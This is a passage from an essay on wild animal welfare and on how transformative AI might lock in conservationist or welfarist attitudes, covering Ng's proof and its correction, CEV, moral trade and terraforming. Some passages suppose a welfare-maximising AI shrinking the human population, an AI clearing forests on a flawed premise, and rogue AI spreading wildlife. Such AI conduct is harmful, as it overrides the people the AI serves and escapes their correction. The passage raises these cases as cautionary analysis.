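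A welfarist could also favour wolves. Suppose a valley has 1,000 elk and no wolves, and 150 elk starve every winter. After wolves arrive, the herd shrinks to 600, and each year the wolves kill 80 elk while another 20 starve. For a welfarist, whether this is an improvement depends on whether being killed by wolves is worse than starving, how much the surviving elk suffer from fear, and whether an elk's life is worth living. A conservationist could vote on the wolves without knowing any of this.

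### Animals that die young

Many welfarists believe that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature, mainly because most animals die soon after they are born. According to figures Ng reproduces, a starling lays 4 to 6 eggs in a clutch, a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 in a brood, and a common scallop produces about two million at one spawning. If the bullfrog population is stable and a female lays 10,000 eggs in her life, on average only two of her offspring live to breed and the other 9,998 die first.

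Ng thinks an animal that starves or is eaten before it can mate probably suffers more than it enjoys. In his example, each adult has ten offspring, of which three survive. If a survivor's life is worth 2 units of welfare and each of the other lives is worth −1, the total is 3 × 2 − 7 = −1. If each adult had five offspring and two survived, the total would be 2 × 2 − 3 = +1. Fewer births would therefore make total welfare positive without improving any individual's life.

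He adds that, in a standard model of competing species, birth rates do not affect how many animals are alive in the long run, so people might be able to lower birth rates and still have as many frogs. This would satisfy someone who only wanted to keep frogs in the pond, but not someone who agreed with Soulé that evolution is good, because natural selection works through those early deaths.

The argument from numbers is incomplete because many of the 9,998 die as eggs, before they can feel anything, and nobody knows how much a newly hatched tadpole feels. If most of the 9,998 feel nothing before they die, the few animals that grow up could have most of the experiences in the pond.

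### A proof and its correction

Ng also tried to show from evolutionary theory that suffering predominates. Feelings use energy, so animals should have them only if they are useful. An animal is motivated by the difference between the enjoyment it gets from success and the suffering it gets from failure. Ng assumed that each extra unit of either feeling takes more energy than the last, so creating a large difference takes less energy with some of both than with enjoyment alone. Since far more animals fail than succeed, he concluded that total suffering must exceed total enjoyment, which he called the Buddhist Premise.

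Freitas-Groff found an error in the argument, and he and Ng published a correction in 2019. If *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds, suffering uses resources *n* times as often as enjoyment does, so evolution should make each failure hurt less. Whether total suffering is still larger depends on how quickly the returns diminish.

To see why, suppose that spending an amount *C* on a feeling produces an intensity of *C*^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. From the conditions that Groff and Ng give, one can work out that total suffering divided by total enjoyment is

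*n*^((1 − 2*a*)/(1 − *a*)).

If 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds and *a* is 1/4, there is about 22 times as much suffering as enjoyment. If *a* is 1/2, the two are equal. If *a* is 3/4, there is 10,000 times as much enjoyment as suffering. Returns diminish in all three cases, as Ng assumes, so his conclusion does not follow from that assumption. It does follow under the stricter condition that returns still diminish when the function is squared, which here means that *a* is less than 1/2.

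Nobody has measured this curve in any animal. Groff and Ng conclude that evolutionary theory alone should leave us agnostic. They also tried a logarithmic curve, which research on human perception makes somewhat plausible. Either suffering or enjoyment could again be greater, but the balance leaned further towards suffering for animals with more intense experiences.

Freitas-Groff (2019), in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer*, stresses that the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates. He also found that many writers who said suffering predominates cited several sources that all relied on Ng's paper, so the apparent consensus rested partly on a conclusion Ng had wrongly drawn from a diagram.

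### Can anyone tell whether wild lives are good?

Gloor (2026), in *Don't Overupdate on Evolutionary Cost-Balancing Arguments*, thinks we can learn little from either Ng's model or its correction. He finds it plausible that an adult mayfly, which lives for a day or two, feels little when it loses a leg. But he argues that a baby sea turtle needs to feel pain, even though a bird will probably eat it on the beach, because it will need its flippers for 50 years or more if it survives. Delaying the capacity for pain until the turtle reached safety would give it no evolutionary advantage.

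Gloor adds that some bad feelings have to persist to be useful. An animal that got used to hunger would stop looking for food, and prey that stopped being afraid would soon be eaten. Other suffering has no use, such as arthritis in an animal too old to breed. Natural selection removes chronic misery less readily than chronic joy, because an animal in constant pain can often still reproduce, while one in constant bliss would probably neglect to eat.

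Freitas-Groff agrees that such arguments deserve little weight, and Gloor recommends studying individual animals closely instead. Jim Buhler is less sure that observation would be more reliable than theory. He argues that evolution favours suffering directly, partly because punishment often motivates animals better than reward.

Graham says scientists know almost nothing about the welfare of the most numerous wild animals. Measuring stress does not by itself show how an animal feels, because stress can rise with pleasure as well as pain. She expects AI to speed up modelling long before robots can collect blood samples in a forest. In that case, AI systems could soon give detailed answers about how to improve an ecosystem with very little evidence about how the animals in it feel.

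The reasonable position for now is that nobody knows whether most wild lives are good or bad. Eckerström Liedholm, who also works at Wild Animal Initiative, says he is very uncertain and thinks it only somewhat more likely than not that suffering predominates. That is an equally weak basis for redesigning nature and for a treaty that would keep it the same forever.

### What the public would accept

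Eckerström Liedholm reports that in 2025 Willem Sleegers and colleagues found some public support for helping wild animals in certain narrow ways. He doubts that people who approve of such help would also approve of changing whole ecosystems for the animals' sake. People also care much less about rats and flies than about more appealing animals.

A Dutch experiment shows how quickly attitudes can change when people see animals starve. The managers of the Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced nature reserve near Amsterdam, did not feed its deer, horses and cattle, and let their numbers rise and fall. In the winter of 2017–18 more than 3,000 died, most of them shot by rangers because they were starving. Protesters threw hay over the fence, and the provincial government later decided to keep far fewer of these animals there. Nobody tried to feed the young fish in the reserve's marshes. Many of the protesters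 may have seen the deer, horses and cattle as neglected livestock, because people had put them in the reserve and fenced them in.

At the online symposium that Toby Tremlett organised in March 2026, Alistair Stewart suggested that people's sympathy for wild animals might be enough to get their suffering reduced. Stewart argued that most people are at least a little sad to see hyenas eat a baby gazelle alive, and that if they asked a powerful enough AGI to prevent this while keeping the beauty of nature, it would find a way. Another participant, Jo, thought wild animal welfare was too niche a cause for people to change their minds about it deliberately.

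Jo also doubted that good intentions would help much. In Jo's view, the total welfare of animals has so far depended on how people use land and hardly at all on how they feel about animals. If wild animals' lives are mostly bad, a society that disliked wildlife could be better for animals than one that loved it, because it might keep far fewer of them.

### How conservationism could become permanent

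The wish to preserve nature can be locked in only if it survives the transition to transformative AI. Some support for preservation may disappear, because people with advanced technology would depend less on bees and forests. A fast-growing economy might also need the land for power stations and factories. But Vaintrob and West expect that animals will stop being economically useful, so most of those that remain will exist because people are attached to them. They therefore think wild animals are the most likely to be suffering after the transition.

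Conservationism also has far more legal support than welfarism. In December 2022, nearly 200 countries agreed to conserve at least 30% of the world's land and 30% of its seas by 2030. A treaty that allows protected areas on the high seas came into force in January 2026. Ecuador's constitution gives nature the right to have its life cycles and evolutionary processes maintained. No comparable agreement sets a target for the welfare of wild animals.

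Governments often miss conservation targets because guards are expensive and logging is profitable. AI could patrol every reserve with drones and report every felled tree. That would do much good, since extinction is hard to reverse and today's enforcement is too weak to prevent it. However, the patrols could also stop people from helping the animals that live in the reserves.

Suppose that in 2035 many countries sign a treaty that protects natural processes in the seas around Antarctica, and hand enforcement to AI. In 2060 a vet develops a vaccine against a disease that slowly blinds seals. The disease is a natural process, so the patrol boats turn her back. She asks the governments to amend the treaty, which they can do only if all of them agree. One refuses because its voters like the idea of a place that people never touch, so seals keep going blind from the disease for as long as the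 treaty lasts.

Vaintrob and West worry about vaguer agreements that would let historical practices continue. These could preserve farming and also keep wildlife roughly as it is now.

AI systems could also learn the attitude without any treaty. People use "natural" as praise for forests, yogurt and shampoo, and language models learn from what people write. Wildlife agencies usually tell the public not to feed starving deer, for good reasons such as the risk of spreading disease. A model might learn that people should leave wild animals alone without learning why, and could then keep giving that advice after AI had made it safe to help.

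### Would developers build deep ecology into AI?

Participants in Tremlett's symposium disagreed about how likely this is. Deep ecology, a term coined by the philosopher Arne Naess, is the view that living things and ecosystems have value whether or not they are useful to people. Jo predicted that it would not be among the values that control AGI, because biodiversity would be less useful by then and ideas that favour wild animals would lose popularity as a result. Jo also thought that few people in AI companies are committed ecologists, partly because of political divisions. Jo wondered whether environmentalists' hostility to AI might be good for animals if it kept those companies unsympathetic to ecology.

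Lee Wall, who had recently finished a fellowship on AI and biology, replied that a value can last without being useful for anything else. People might want AI to respect nature for its own sake, just as they might want it to be honest. Wall found it harder to imagine a lasting preference for slaughtered meat, or lasting state regulations on cultivated meat, than a lasting moral intuition that wild systems are good as they are.

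Jo then conceded that deep ecology might well end up locked in. The remaining disagreement was about what today's developers believe, and there is already some evidence against Jo's prediction. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect what it inherits and cannot replace, including in the natural world. This request is much milder than deep ecology, and the constitution also lists animal welfare as a consideration. But the request shows that a developer can write respect for nature into an AI without being a committed ecologist, because such respect sounds like good sense to most people.

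Wall's view is more convincing. Conservationism does not need an industry to support it, and almost nobody campaigns against it. A company would get far fewer complaints for training its AI to leave nature alone than for training it to stop wolves from hunting.

### Fixing welfarism too early

A permanent commitment to animals' welfare could also go wrong. Dearnaley spent much of a year trying to design an ethical system that gave moral weight to every animal that can feel, and concluded that this was practically impossible without extremely advanced technology.

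His main objection, which he calls the "tyranny of the tiny", starts from an estimate that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person. If an AI maximised total welfare and counted each ant as much as a person, human interests would count for almost nothing. One person also uses as many resources as about ten million ants, so the AI could increase the total by reducing the human population and feeding more ants, and then by replacing the ants with something smaller.

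Giving more intelligent animals more weight does not necessarily solve the problem. Dearnaley tries weighting each animal by the logarithm of its number of synapses, the connections between brain cells. A person then gets about 14 units and an ant about 8, so the ants still outweigh humanity by more than a million to one. An ant needs only a ten-millionth of a person's resources, so the AI will prefer ants unless an ant's weight is at most a ten-millionth of a person's. Dearnaley thinks the weights would have to be roughly proportional to what each animal consumes, and he admits the only reason to choose them is to get the answer we want.

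This is a strong objection to an AI that maximises the sum of everyone's welfare, but few welfarists want to build one. Singer's principle gives equal weight to equal pains, and an ant's pain, if it has any, may be far slighter than a person's. Guaranteeing humans food, homes and safety would prevent the worst outcome, whatever weight the AI gave to ants. But it would not settle how the AI should treat ants, or the soil arthropods, which outnumber ants by about 500 to one. If designers fixed the weights before anyone knew whether mites can feel, a small error in them could determine what happens to most animals on Earth.

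The history of Ng's proof shows how such an error could happen. An AI that had read the literature in 2018 would have found many sources saying that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature. Groff and Ng mention that some writers thought this could justify destroying habitats. If people had fixed that conclusion in a powerful AI, it might have cleared a great deal of forest before anyone found the mistake in the proof, which went unnoticed for 24 years.

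Even a successful intervention could be hard to stop. Dearnaley writes that to end hunger, disease and predation in the wild, an AI would have to make artificial food for predators, including crustaceans a millimetre long, and use robots to stop them from hunting anyway. Since nothing else would limit the animals' numbers, it would also have to give every species birth control. If the AI stopped, the animals would multiply and then starve, so people might have to keep it running even if they came to regret the intervention.

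Small interventions avoid much of this danger. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) makes a precautionary case for helping wild animals while taking seriously the objection that nature is too complex to predict. If people vaccinated the seals in one bay, they could compare them with unvaccinated seals in the next bay and stop if something went wrong.

### Taking animals to other planets

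Terraforming means changing a planet so that life from Earth can survive there. If AI greatly speeds up research and manufacturing, people may be able to do this much sooner than they now expect. Graham thinks that, of all the issues affecting wild animals, space exploration may have the fewest people working on it relative to its importance.

People might spread wildlife because they love it. *Does Focusing on Animal Welfare Make Sense If You're AI-Pilled?* (2026) suggests that they may want rainforests and nature reserves throughout the universe. It supports the idea but raises the concern that people would copy Earth's ecosystems exactly, including the suffering, because that is the obvious default. It might be possible to build beautiful ecosystems where the animals cannot feel or are all peaceful herbivores, but somebody would have to design them that way.

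Conservationism does not clearly require any of this. Someone who wants people to leave nature alone might want Mars to stay a desert, while someone who thinks, as Soulé did, that diversity and evolution are good might prefer a Mars with forests. Locking in conservationism could therefore keep life off other planets or spread it to them, depending on how the attitude is worded.

Seeding a planet with wildlife would be much harder to reverse than opening a farm. Farmed animals disappear if people stop breeding them, but wild animals breed without help. Once insects had spread across a planet, removing them could mean sterilising it, and by then some people would want to conserve its unique wildlife. If the planet were fifty light years away, people on Earth would learn of any problem fifty years late, and their help might take centuries to arrive. If star systems are also easy to defend, outsiders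 could not force a settler to stop.

Wild animal suffering could also increase far more than it could decrease, as Eckerström Liedholm points out. On Earth it can fall only to zero, but people could seed vast numbers of planets or run vast numbers of simulations of animals. Creating a thousand planets with as much wild suffering as Earth would add a thousand times the suffering that ending it on Earth would remove.

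If wild lives are good, seeding would multiply happiness in the same way. Someone who cares equally about suffering and happiness, and has no idea which predominates, would therefore expect seeding to make no difference on balance. Eckerström Liedholm argues that such a person should still want to find out which predominates before anyone makes a permanent decision, and cites Asher Soryl and Anders Sandberg (2025) in support. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness would expect seeding to do more harm than good, even if the two are equally likely to predominate.

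In 2021, the philosopher Gary O'Brien argued against directed panspermia, which means sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that complex life will evolve. His reason was that any animals that evolved might well have lives like those of wild animals on Earth. Animals appeared here roughly three billion years after the first microbes, so the people who launched such a mission would never see the result. According to Buhler, O'Brien also argues that evolution indirectly selects for suffering. If so, the problem would not be limited to Earth.

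Gloor argues that seeding planets with wildlife should never be anyone's top priority, even if they think wild animals are mostly happy, because there are better ways to create happiness than Darwinian ecosystems. That may be right for people whose goal is happiness, but it would not persuade someone who values wilderness for its own sake.

### Is friendly AI more likely to spread wildlife?

At the symposium, Jo put the chance that a rogue AI would spread animals to other planets at 0.1%, or perhaps much less. Jo thought an AI friendly to humans would be at least ten times as likely to do so, a chance of at least 1%.

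Suppose Jo is right that wild lives are bad on the whole, and that an AI which terraforms at all creates 10,000 planets like Earth, a number invented for illustration. If the wild suffering on Earth again counts as 1, the expected added suffering is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 with a rogue AI and 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 with a friendly one. Ending all the wild suffering on Earth would remove only 1. A future that went well for humans would then be worse for animals on average, even though in 99 cases out of 100 no animals would leave Earth.

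The answer changes with fewer planets. If a friendly AI would end wild suffering on Earth and a rogue one would leave it as it is, the friendly AI would be better as long as fewer than about 110 planets were terraformed.

Tremlett countered that terraforming requires the most capable AI, which may also be the hardest to align, so alignment may have failed in most futures with terraformed planets. This could be true without contradicting Jo's figures, which imply that a friendly AI is ten times as likely to terraform as a rogue one. If rogue AI is five times as likely as friendly AI, friendly AI still accounts for two-thirds of the terraforming. Rogue AI would account for most of it only if it were more than ten times as likely as friendly AI.

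Tremlett's argument is stronger if friendly systems tend to be weaker, since they might then be unable to terraform. Jo accepted that this might undermine the tenfold difference, but was not sure that the strongest AI is much harder to align, or that terraforming requires such a system.

Wall also questioned the figures, asking why an AI aligned with human values would put animals on other planets at all, unless someone had built deep ecology into it. The AI might do so by accident, or because people wanted "Pet Planets" for entertainment. If Wall is right, the chance of terraforming depends heavily on whether conservationism is locked in first.

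Jo held these views tentatively, did not treat them as a guide to action, and did not think they made work on AI safety harmful. That caution is sensible because the conclusion comes from multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous number of planets. Vaintrob and West distrust arguments in which high stakes make up for tiny chances of success, since one can just as easily imagine the same action doing harm. They want a concrete reason to expect a lasting effect. Preventing the first shipment of animals to another planet might meet that standard, because it is much easier to see how a living ecosystem would last than how a company's pledge about hens would.

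### What the rules on space now cover

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, publishes guidelines for this. The guidelines are strict for spacecraft that land on Mars, where microbes from Earth might survive and scientists might mistake them for Martian life. They are much looser for Venus, where scientists think contamination is unlikely to interfere with research.

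Settling Venus may be better for animals than settling Mars. Graham reports that a colleague interested in astrobiology would worry much more about settling Mars. People would probably live on the surface there and might want wildlife around them. On Venus, temperatures are safe only high in the atmosphere, so people would live in something more like a space station and would be less likely to bring animals.

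The guidelines are not legally binding, and people have already bypassed them when sending animals to the Moon. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft crashed there carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, which are animals less than a millimetre long that can survive for years without water. An American foundation had added them without telling the organisation that ran the mission. The tardigrades cannot breed on the Moon, so they will not start an ecosystem there.

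More importantly, the guidelines exist to protect scientific research and to keep any alien microbes from harming Earth. They do not cover the welfare of animals taken to other planets. If scientists became convinced that Mars had never had life, the main reason for keeping Earth's animals off it would disappear.

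## Would better reasoning and greater wealth dissolve these attitudes?

People who put every human convenience before the interests of animals, or who want nature left alone whatever happens to the animals in it, might change their minds if they thought about it long enough. An attitude that everyone would drop on reflection is hard to lock in unless somebody stops them from reflecting. Wealth might help too, because people who can spare animals while giving up almost nothing need to care about them only a little to do so.

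### The case that better reasoning would help animals

Many moral disagreements come from factual mistakes, or from errors of reasoning that people recognize once somebody points them out, and AI advisers could correct both for everyone. For example, a man in 2040 who loves his dog and eats pork might tell his superintelligent adviser that pigs are too stupid to matter. The adviser could show him pigs solving problems that his dog can't. If he then said that people have always eaten pigs, it could ask whether he accepts that argument for other old customs. After a few such conversations, he would either give up pork or admit that he has no reason for eating it that he would defend.

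Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes, have more reason to hope that better reasoning would change these attitudes. If it is true that a pig's pain matters, a good enough reasoner might discover it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggests that philosophy has moved slowly because human brains are badly suited to it. A superintelligence might easily see that sentience, the capacity to have good and bad experiences, is what makes a being matter.

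Several people in Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026), a discussion thread on the EA Forum, thought better reasoning would lead to concern for animals. Ronak Mehta found it implausible that a superintelligence would single out humans from all other creatures that can feel. A commenter called Camille struggled to imagine any process of careful reflection that got animals wrong, unless animals feel nothing or morality is very strange. Michael Dickens had been reasonably confident of something similar, but was no longer sure when he wrote *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (2026).

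### What convergence would require

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that reflection would lead people to the same moral views. They argue that reflection alone would produce a future nearly as good as possible only if most people with power reached the correct moral view and acted on it. Those people would also have to want to do good whatever that turned out to involve. Someone who campaigns for stray dogs does not meet this condition if she would ignore proof that fish needed her help more.

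If moral realism is true, the right view may be so far from what people now want that it seems alien to them. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people who love bacon have a reason not to find out whether eating pigs is wrong. If it doesn't, they may learn that it is wrong and keep eating bacon, much as people who think they should give more to charity often don't.

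If there are no moral truths, people will reflect from different intuitions and by different methods, and nothing will make their views converge. Even two people who decided to maximise happiness would still have to agree on what happiness is and which minds produce it most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse think today's broad agreement is weak evidence that views would converge with more reflection, because people have reflected so little. Two people who set out walking from the same spot will be close together after ten metres, whichever directions they take, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

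They also doubt that past moral progress will continue by itself. Oppressed people won much of it by arguing, striking and marching. Chickens cannot do any of this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Besides, anyone who grew up with modern values will naturally think history has been moving in the right direction.

This is a good argument against expecting agreement on the best possible future, but closing the worst chicken sheds would take far less agreement. People who disagree about what happiness is can still agree that a hen with a broken leg in a crowded shed is not happy. Reflection therefore seems more likely to end cruelties that hardly anyone defends than to settle whether to vaccinate wild seals, since thoughtful people start with different ideas of what nature is for.

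### Clever minds with other aims

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could therefore understand pigs' suffering better than any vet and use that knowledge to fit more pigs into a shed. Elif Özdemir argued in Tremlett's thread that, from an animal's point of view, humanity already looks like a superintelligence with the wrong goals. People have become far more capable, and have used their abilities to override animals' most basic interests for trivial benefits. Özdemir adds that people who worry about alignment don't expect AI to become kind to humans just by becoming cleverer, so they should not expect it to become kind to animals that way either.

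The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. An AI trained on human writing has read the arguments against factory farming and might find them convincing. Whether it acts on them depends on its training. In the same thread, Peter Wildeford worries that developers will align AGI with the values of 2025 by having it imitate people, and that it will not "magically converge" on his preferred philosophy.

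### People who would rather not ask

Many people may have a brilliant AI adviser and never ask it about right and wrong. Politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, someone buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that after countless years of reflection he would see no reason to favour his partner over a stranger, but he will probably still buy the present.

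An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade him in an afternoon. One comparison is explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. The priest might follow some of the explanation, but he would have no reason to change how he ran the temple.

People can also reflect within limits they have set in advance. A rancher might ask his AI to think as hard as it can about how to be a good rancher, and a conservationist might ask for the best way to protect natural processes. Both would get better answers every year without ever questioning whether ranching is right or whether natural processes should be protected.

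### Letting an AI do the reflecting

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed a way around people's reluctance to reflect. He describes a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would not just hand him box A. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence should likewise do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, had become the people we would like to be, and had spent longer maturing together.

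This is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The AI acts only where people's improved wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and leave the second alone. CEV aims to avoid the kind of outcome that would have followed if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle.

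Yudkowsky says that under CEV, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might cancel out a weak, confused one held by 60%, so the majority would not necessarily prevail. Arbital concludes that animal advocates would not need to seize control of the process, because few people would get much out of hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide everything else, and a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent the harm.

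Wild animals might do less well. Yudkowsky wanted stopping the AI from doing something to require much less agreement than making it do something specific. Under that rule, a minority who loved untouched wilderness could block a plan to cure wild animals of a disease.

### Whose wishes count at the start?

CEV starts with the wishes of humans alive when the AI runs it. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret proposes starting with the wishes of all sentient beings instead. The AI would build a detailed model of each animal's mind, work out what the animal would want if it could understand its situation, and give that wish direct weight. It would not have to alter the animals themselves.

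Moret asks readers to imagine a version of CEV that consulted only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the AI. The men might decide on reflection to treat women as equals, but no woman should have to rely on that. Moret argues that there is even more reason to worry for animals, because people have already built factory farms for the sake of slightly tastier meals.

Arbital gives three reasons for leaving animals out. If people ought to care about animals, their improved selves will decide to, whereas including animals from the start would build in a possible mistake. Animals' improved selves might also want strange things, such as to rule over other animals. Finally, starting with every living person is a simple rule that people can agree on without fighting over the AI, while animals cannot join or leave the agreement. Moret replies that the same reasoning would once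 have excluded powerless humans, and that if predators' wishes led to vast suffering, the victims' much stronger wish to avoid it would count against those wishes.

An invented example shows how much the starting group can matter. Parasitic worms are slowly killing the deer in a valley, and an AI could wipe out the worms. Of the valley's 100 residents, 70 would still want to leave nature alone after long reflection. The other 30 would want to save the deer and would care twice as much, so they count for two points each. The company that built the AI has ten staff, and six of them would want to save the deer, also at two points each. There are 200 deer, which count for one point each, and a million worms. If the worms can feel anything, each one's wish to live counts for a thousandth of a point.

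| Starting group | Points for leaving the worms | Points for saving the deer | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people of the valley | 70 | 60 | leaves the worms |
| The company's staff | 4 | 12 | saves the deer |
| The people and the deer | 70 | 260 | saves the deer |
| The people, the deer and the worms | 1,070 | 260 | leaves the worms |

Adding up points is much cruder than CEV, and a clever enough AI might find a way to feed the worms on something other than live deer. But if it can't, the choice of starting group may determine the result. *CEV: a utilitarian critique* similarly argues that any choice of minds is arbitrary, so the output will be too. Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which might cover the worms.

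Future animals raise a further problem, because an AI that tried to please everyone who would exist after it acted could create billions of simple digital minds that wanted something trivial, give it to them and ignore everyone else. Moret's AI would instead serve those who exist at each moment, adding newcomers as they appear, so existing beings would decide whether to create such minds.

Moret is unsure whether anyone should try this in practice. An AI designed to care about digital minds might create a great many of them and fail to notice that they were suffering, while an AI that ignored them would have less reason to create them. People who wanted an AI to serve only humans might also fight the plan, and animals could end up worse off than if nobody had proposed it. Arbital describes even the human-only version as far too difficult for a first attempt at superintelligence.

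### When kindness costs almost nothing

Wealth could help animals without changing anyone's moral views. OscarD, another commenter in Tremlett's thread, expects very cheap intelligence to remove most of the trade-offs people face now, so outcomes will depend on what they ultimately value. He thinks more people value animals' welfare than value their suffering.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a woman spends *c* dollars a year on herself and gives *a* dollars to help animals, and her satisfaction is

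ln *c* + *a*/*k*.

An extra dollar spent on herself adds 1/*c*, which shrinks as she spends more, while an extra dollar for animals always adds 1/*k*. She therefore spends the first *k* dollars on herself and gives the rest to animals. If *k* is $10 million, the same concern for animals leads her to give nothing on an income of $50,000 and 99% of an income of $1 billion.

The result is very different if her interest in helping animals also fades as she gives more. With a satisfaction of ln *c* + 0.01 ln *a*, she gives about 1% of her income however rich she is. Today's billionaires look closer to this second case. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could earn $800 billion a year. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. Some selfish wishes, such as a wish to collect galaxies, may also have no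 limit.

Still, 1% could do a lot for animals. One per cent of today's world economy is about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly $35 for each farmed land animal alive at any time. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger and the number of animals stayed the same, that would rise to $3,500 each. But people with a little money to give away may give it to other causes, and those who want more wilderness will be richer too.

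### Paying for what others don't mind giving up

People who care about animals could also buy better treatment for them from people who don't. In Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer on farms, while her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. He agrees, and both think the world is better for it. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by the parties' different moral views.

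Brian Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), applies the idea to wild nature. He imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first AGI, with each side having an even chance of winning everything. If winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, the expected value of racing is 50 for each. The ecologists may care most about variety and large, majestic animals, while the welfarists care about the number of animals that suffer. A deal that removed 60% of the suffering wild animals, mostly insects that the large animals don't depend on, might therefore be worth 60 to each side.

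A bargain could be better still if the two sides cared most about different things. Suppose two equally powerful groups have to agree on how AI will treat the animals in a large country, and each divides 100 points among its goals to show how much it values them. The traditionalists put 80 points on keeping their herds and slaughtering cattle for an annual feast, and 20 on leaving wild animals alone. The welfarists put 90 points on treating hunger and disease in the wild, and 10 on ending the slaughter.

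| Outcome | Value to traditionalists | Value to welfarists |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalists get everything | 100 | 0 |
| Welfarists get everything | 0 | 100 |
| They fight, with even chances | 50 | 50 |
| The feast continues and wild animals get help | 80 | 90 |

Both sides do much better with the deal than they could expect from a fight, but the cattle do not, because they count only through the ten points the welfarists gave them.

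### Where such bargains fail

The weaker side gets less from a bargain. If the welfarists had only a 10% chance of winning, the traditionalists would expect 90 from a fight and would refuse a deal worth 80. The welfarists could still offer to treat animals on only 40% of the wild land. If each side's points for wild animals are proportional to area, that deal would be worth 92 to the traditionalists and 36 to the welfarists, so both would gain. But if the welfarists had no power and nothing to offer, the traditionalists would have no reason to bargain with them. If a handful of people controlled all the AI, perhaps none of them would want to give up anything for animals.

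Trade also fails when both sides care most about the same thing. If the welfarists had put 80 points on ending the slaughter and 20 on wild animals, the deal would give them only 20 points, and they would do better to fight. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people with different moral views dividing up the universe, with one group keeping the Milky Way and another taking the other galaxies. This works if each side mainly wants to live by its own values, but someone who thinks slaughter is murder will object to it wherever it happens.

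Tomasik notes that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they may trade it for something else they hold sacred. A rancher who would be insulted by an offer of cash for his herd might give it up for a promise that nobody would ever build on his family's land.

Trade between people who care about animals and people who don't also invites threats. The traditionalists could announce that they will breed a million extra cattle and treat them badly unless the welfarists pay. Ord mentions a milder version, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Arbital describes a case in which 1% of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the alternative to a deal were to pick one person at random to rule, the expected value for everyone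 else would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would prefer even a worthless future to that lottery, so the 1% could demand nearly everything.

The majority could also forbid the trade. Florida's ban on cultivated meat already prevents sales between willing buyers and sellers, and a future government could just as easily ban treating wild animals.

AI could solve the problem of checking that the other side keeps its promises, but it could not so easily solve what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway, and the welfarists have to believe that the feast would not have died out by itself. If the feast would have ended within fifty years as the traditionalists' grandchildren lost interest, the welfarists could keep the slaughter going forever by signing a permanent treaty enforced by AI. A deal that expired after fifty years would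 avoid this. Tomasik gives another reason to wait, which is that the movement to help wild animals is small but may grow, so it would get poor terms now.

### Which attitudes are most exposed?

Keeping farm animals in crowded sheds seems the practice least likely to survive better reasoning and greater wealth. Few people defend it even now, and a rich society could replace it at negligible cost, although cheap substitutes alone may not persuade people to switch. Keeping a small herd on good pasture is much more likely to last, because the owners can afford it and can explain why they like it.

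Better reasoning can change a law only if somebody reconsiders it. Almost anyone who thought about a ban that protected ranchers, for example, would drop it once there were no ranchers left. Better reasoning is less likely to change who owns property, since owners have every reason to keep thinking that they deserve what they have. Property also determines who has anything to trade, so an unequal division at the start would affect every later bargain over animals.

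The belief that humans come first should partly survive better reasoning and greater wealth. Indifference to animals' pain will be harder to excuse when sparing them costs nothing, but Peter Singer and Bernard Williams both thought for decades about whether humans should come first and still disagreed. Greater wealth might make the question matter less, because people who can build anywhere don't have to drain a marsh to get a house.

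Of these attitudes, the wish to keep wild nature as it is looks the most likely to survive better reasoning and greater wealth. Some people hold it only because they have never considered that most tadpoles die young, and they might change their minds if they did. Others might accept lifelike robot animals that feel no pain in place of real ones, as Tomasik suggests. But Soulé and Callicott knew how much animals suffer in the wild and valued natural processes anyway. More information about that suffering would not change the minds of people like them, and greater wealth would let them protect more land.

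## How likely is lock-in, and can anyone estimate it?

An attitude could survive every argument against it and still disappear in the upheaval of the transition, or it could last for centuries without anyone making it permanent. Estimating the chance of lock-in requires guesses about technology, politics and morality at once. Several people have published estimates anyway, but these measure quite different things, and none gives the chance that a particular feature of the present will be locked in.

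### A third of the variance

MacAskill's essay on path-dependence for Forethought gives the broadest estimate. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. It is their average squared distance from the mean.

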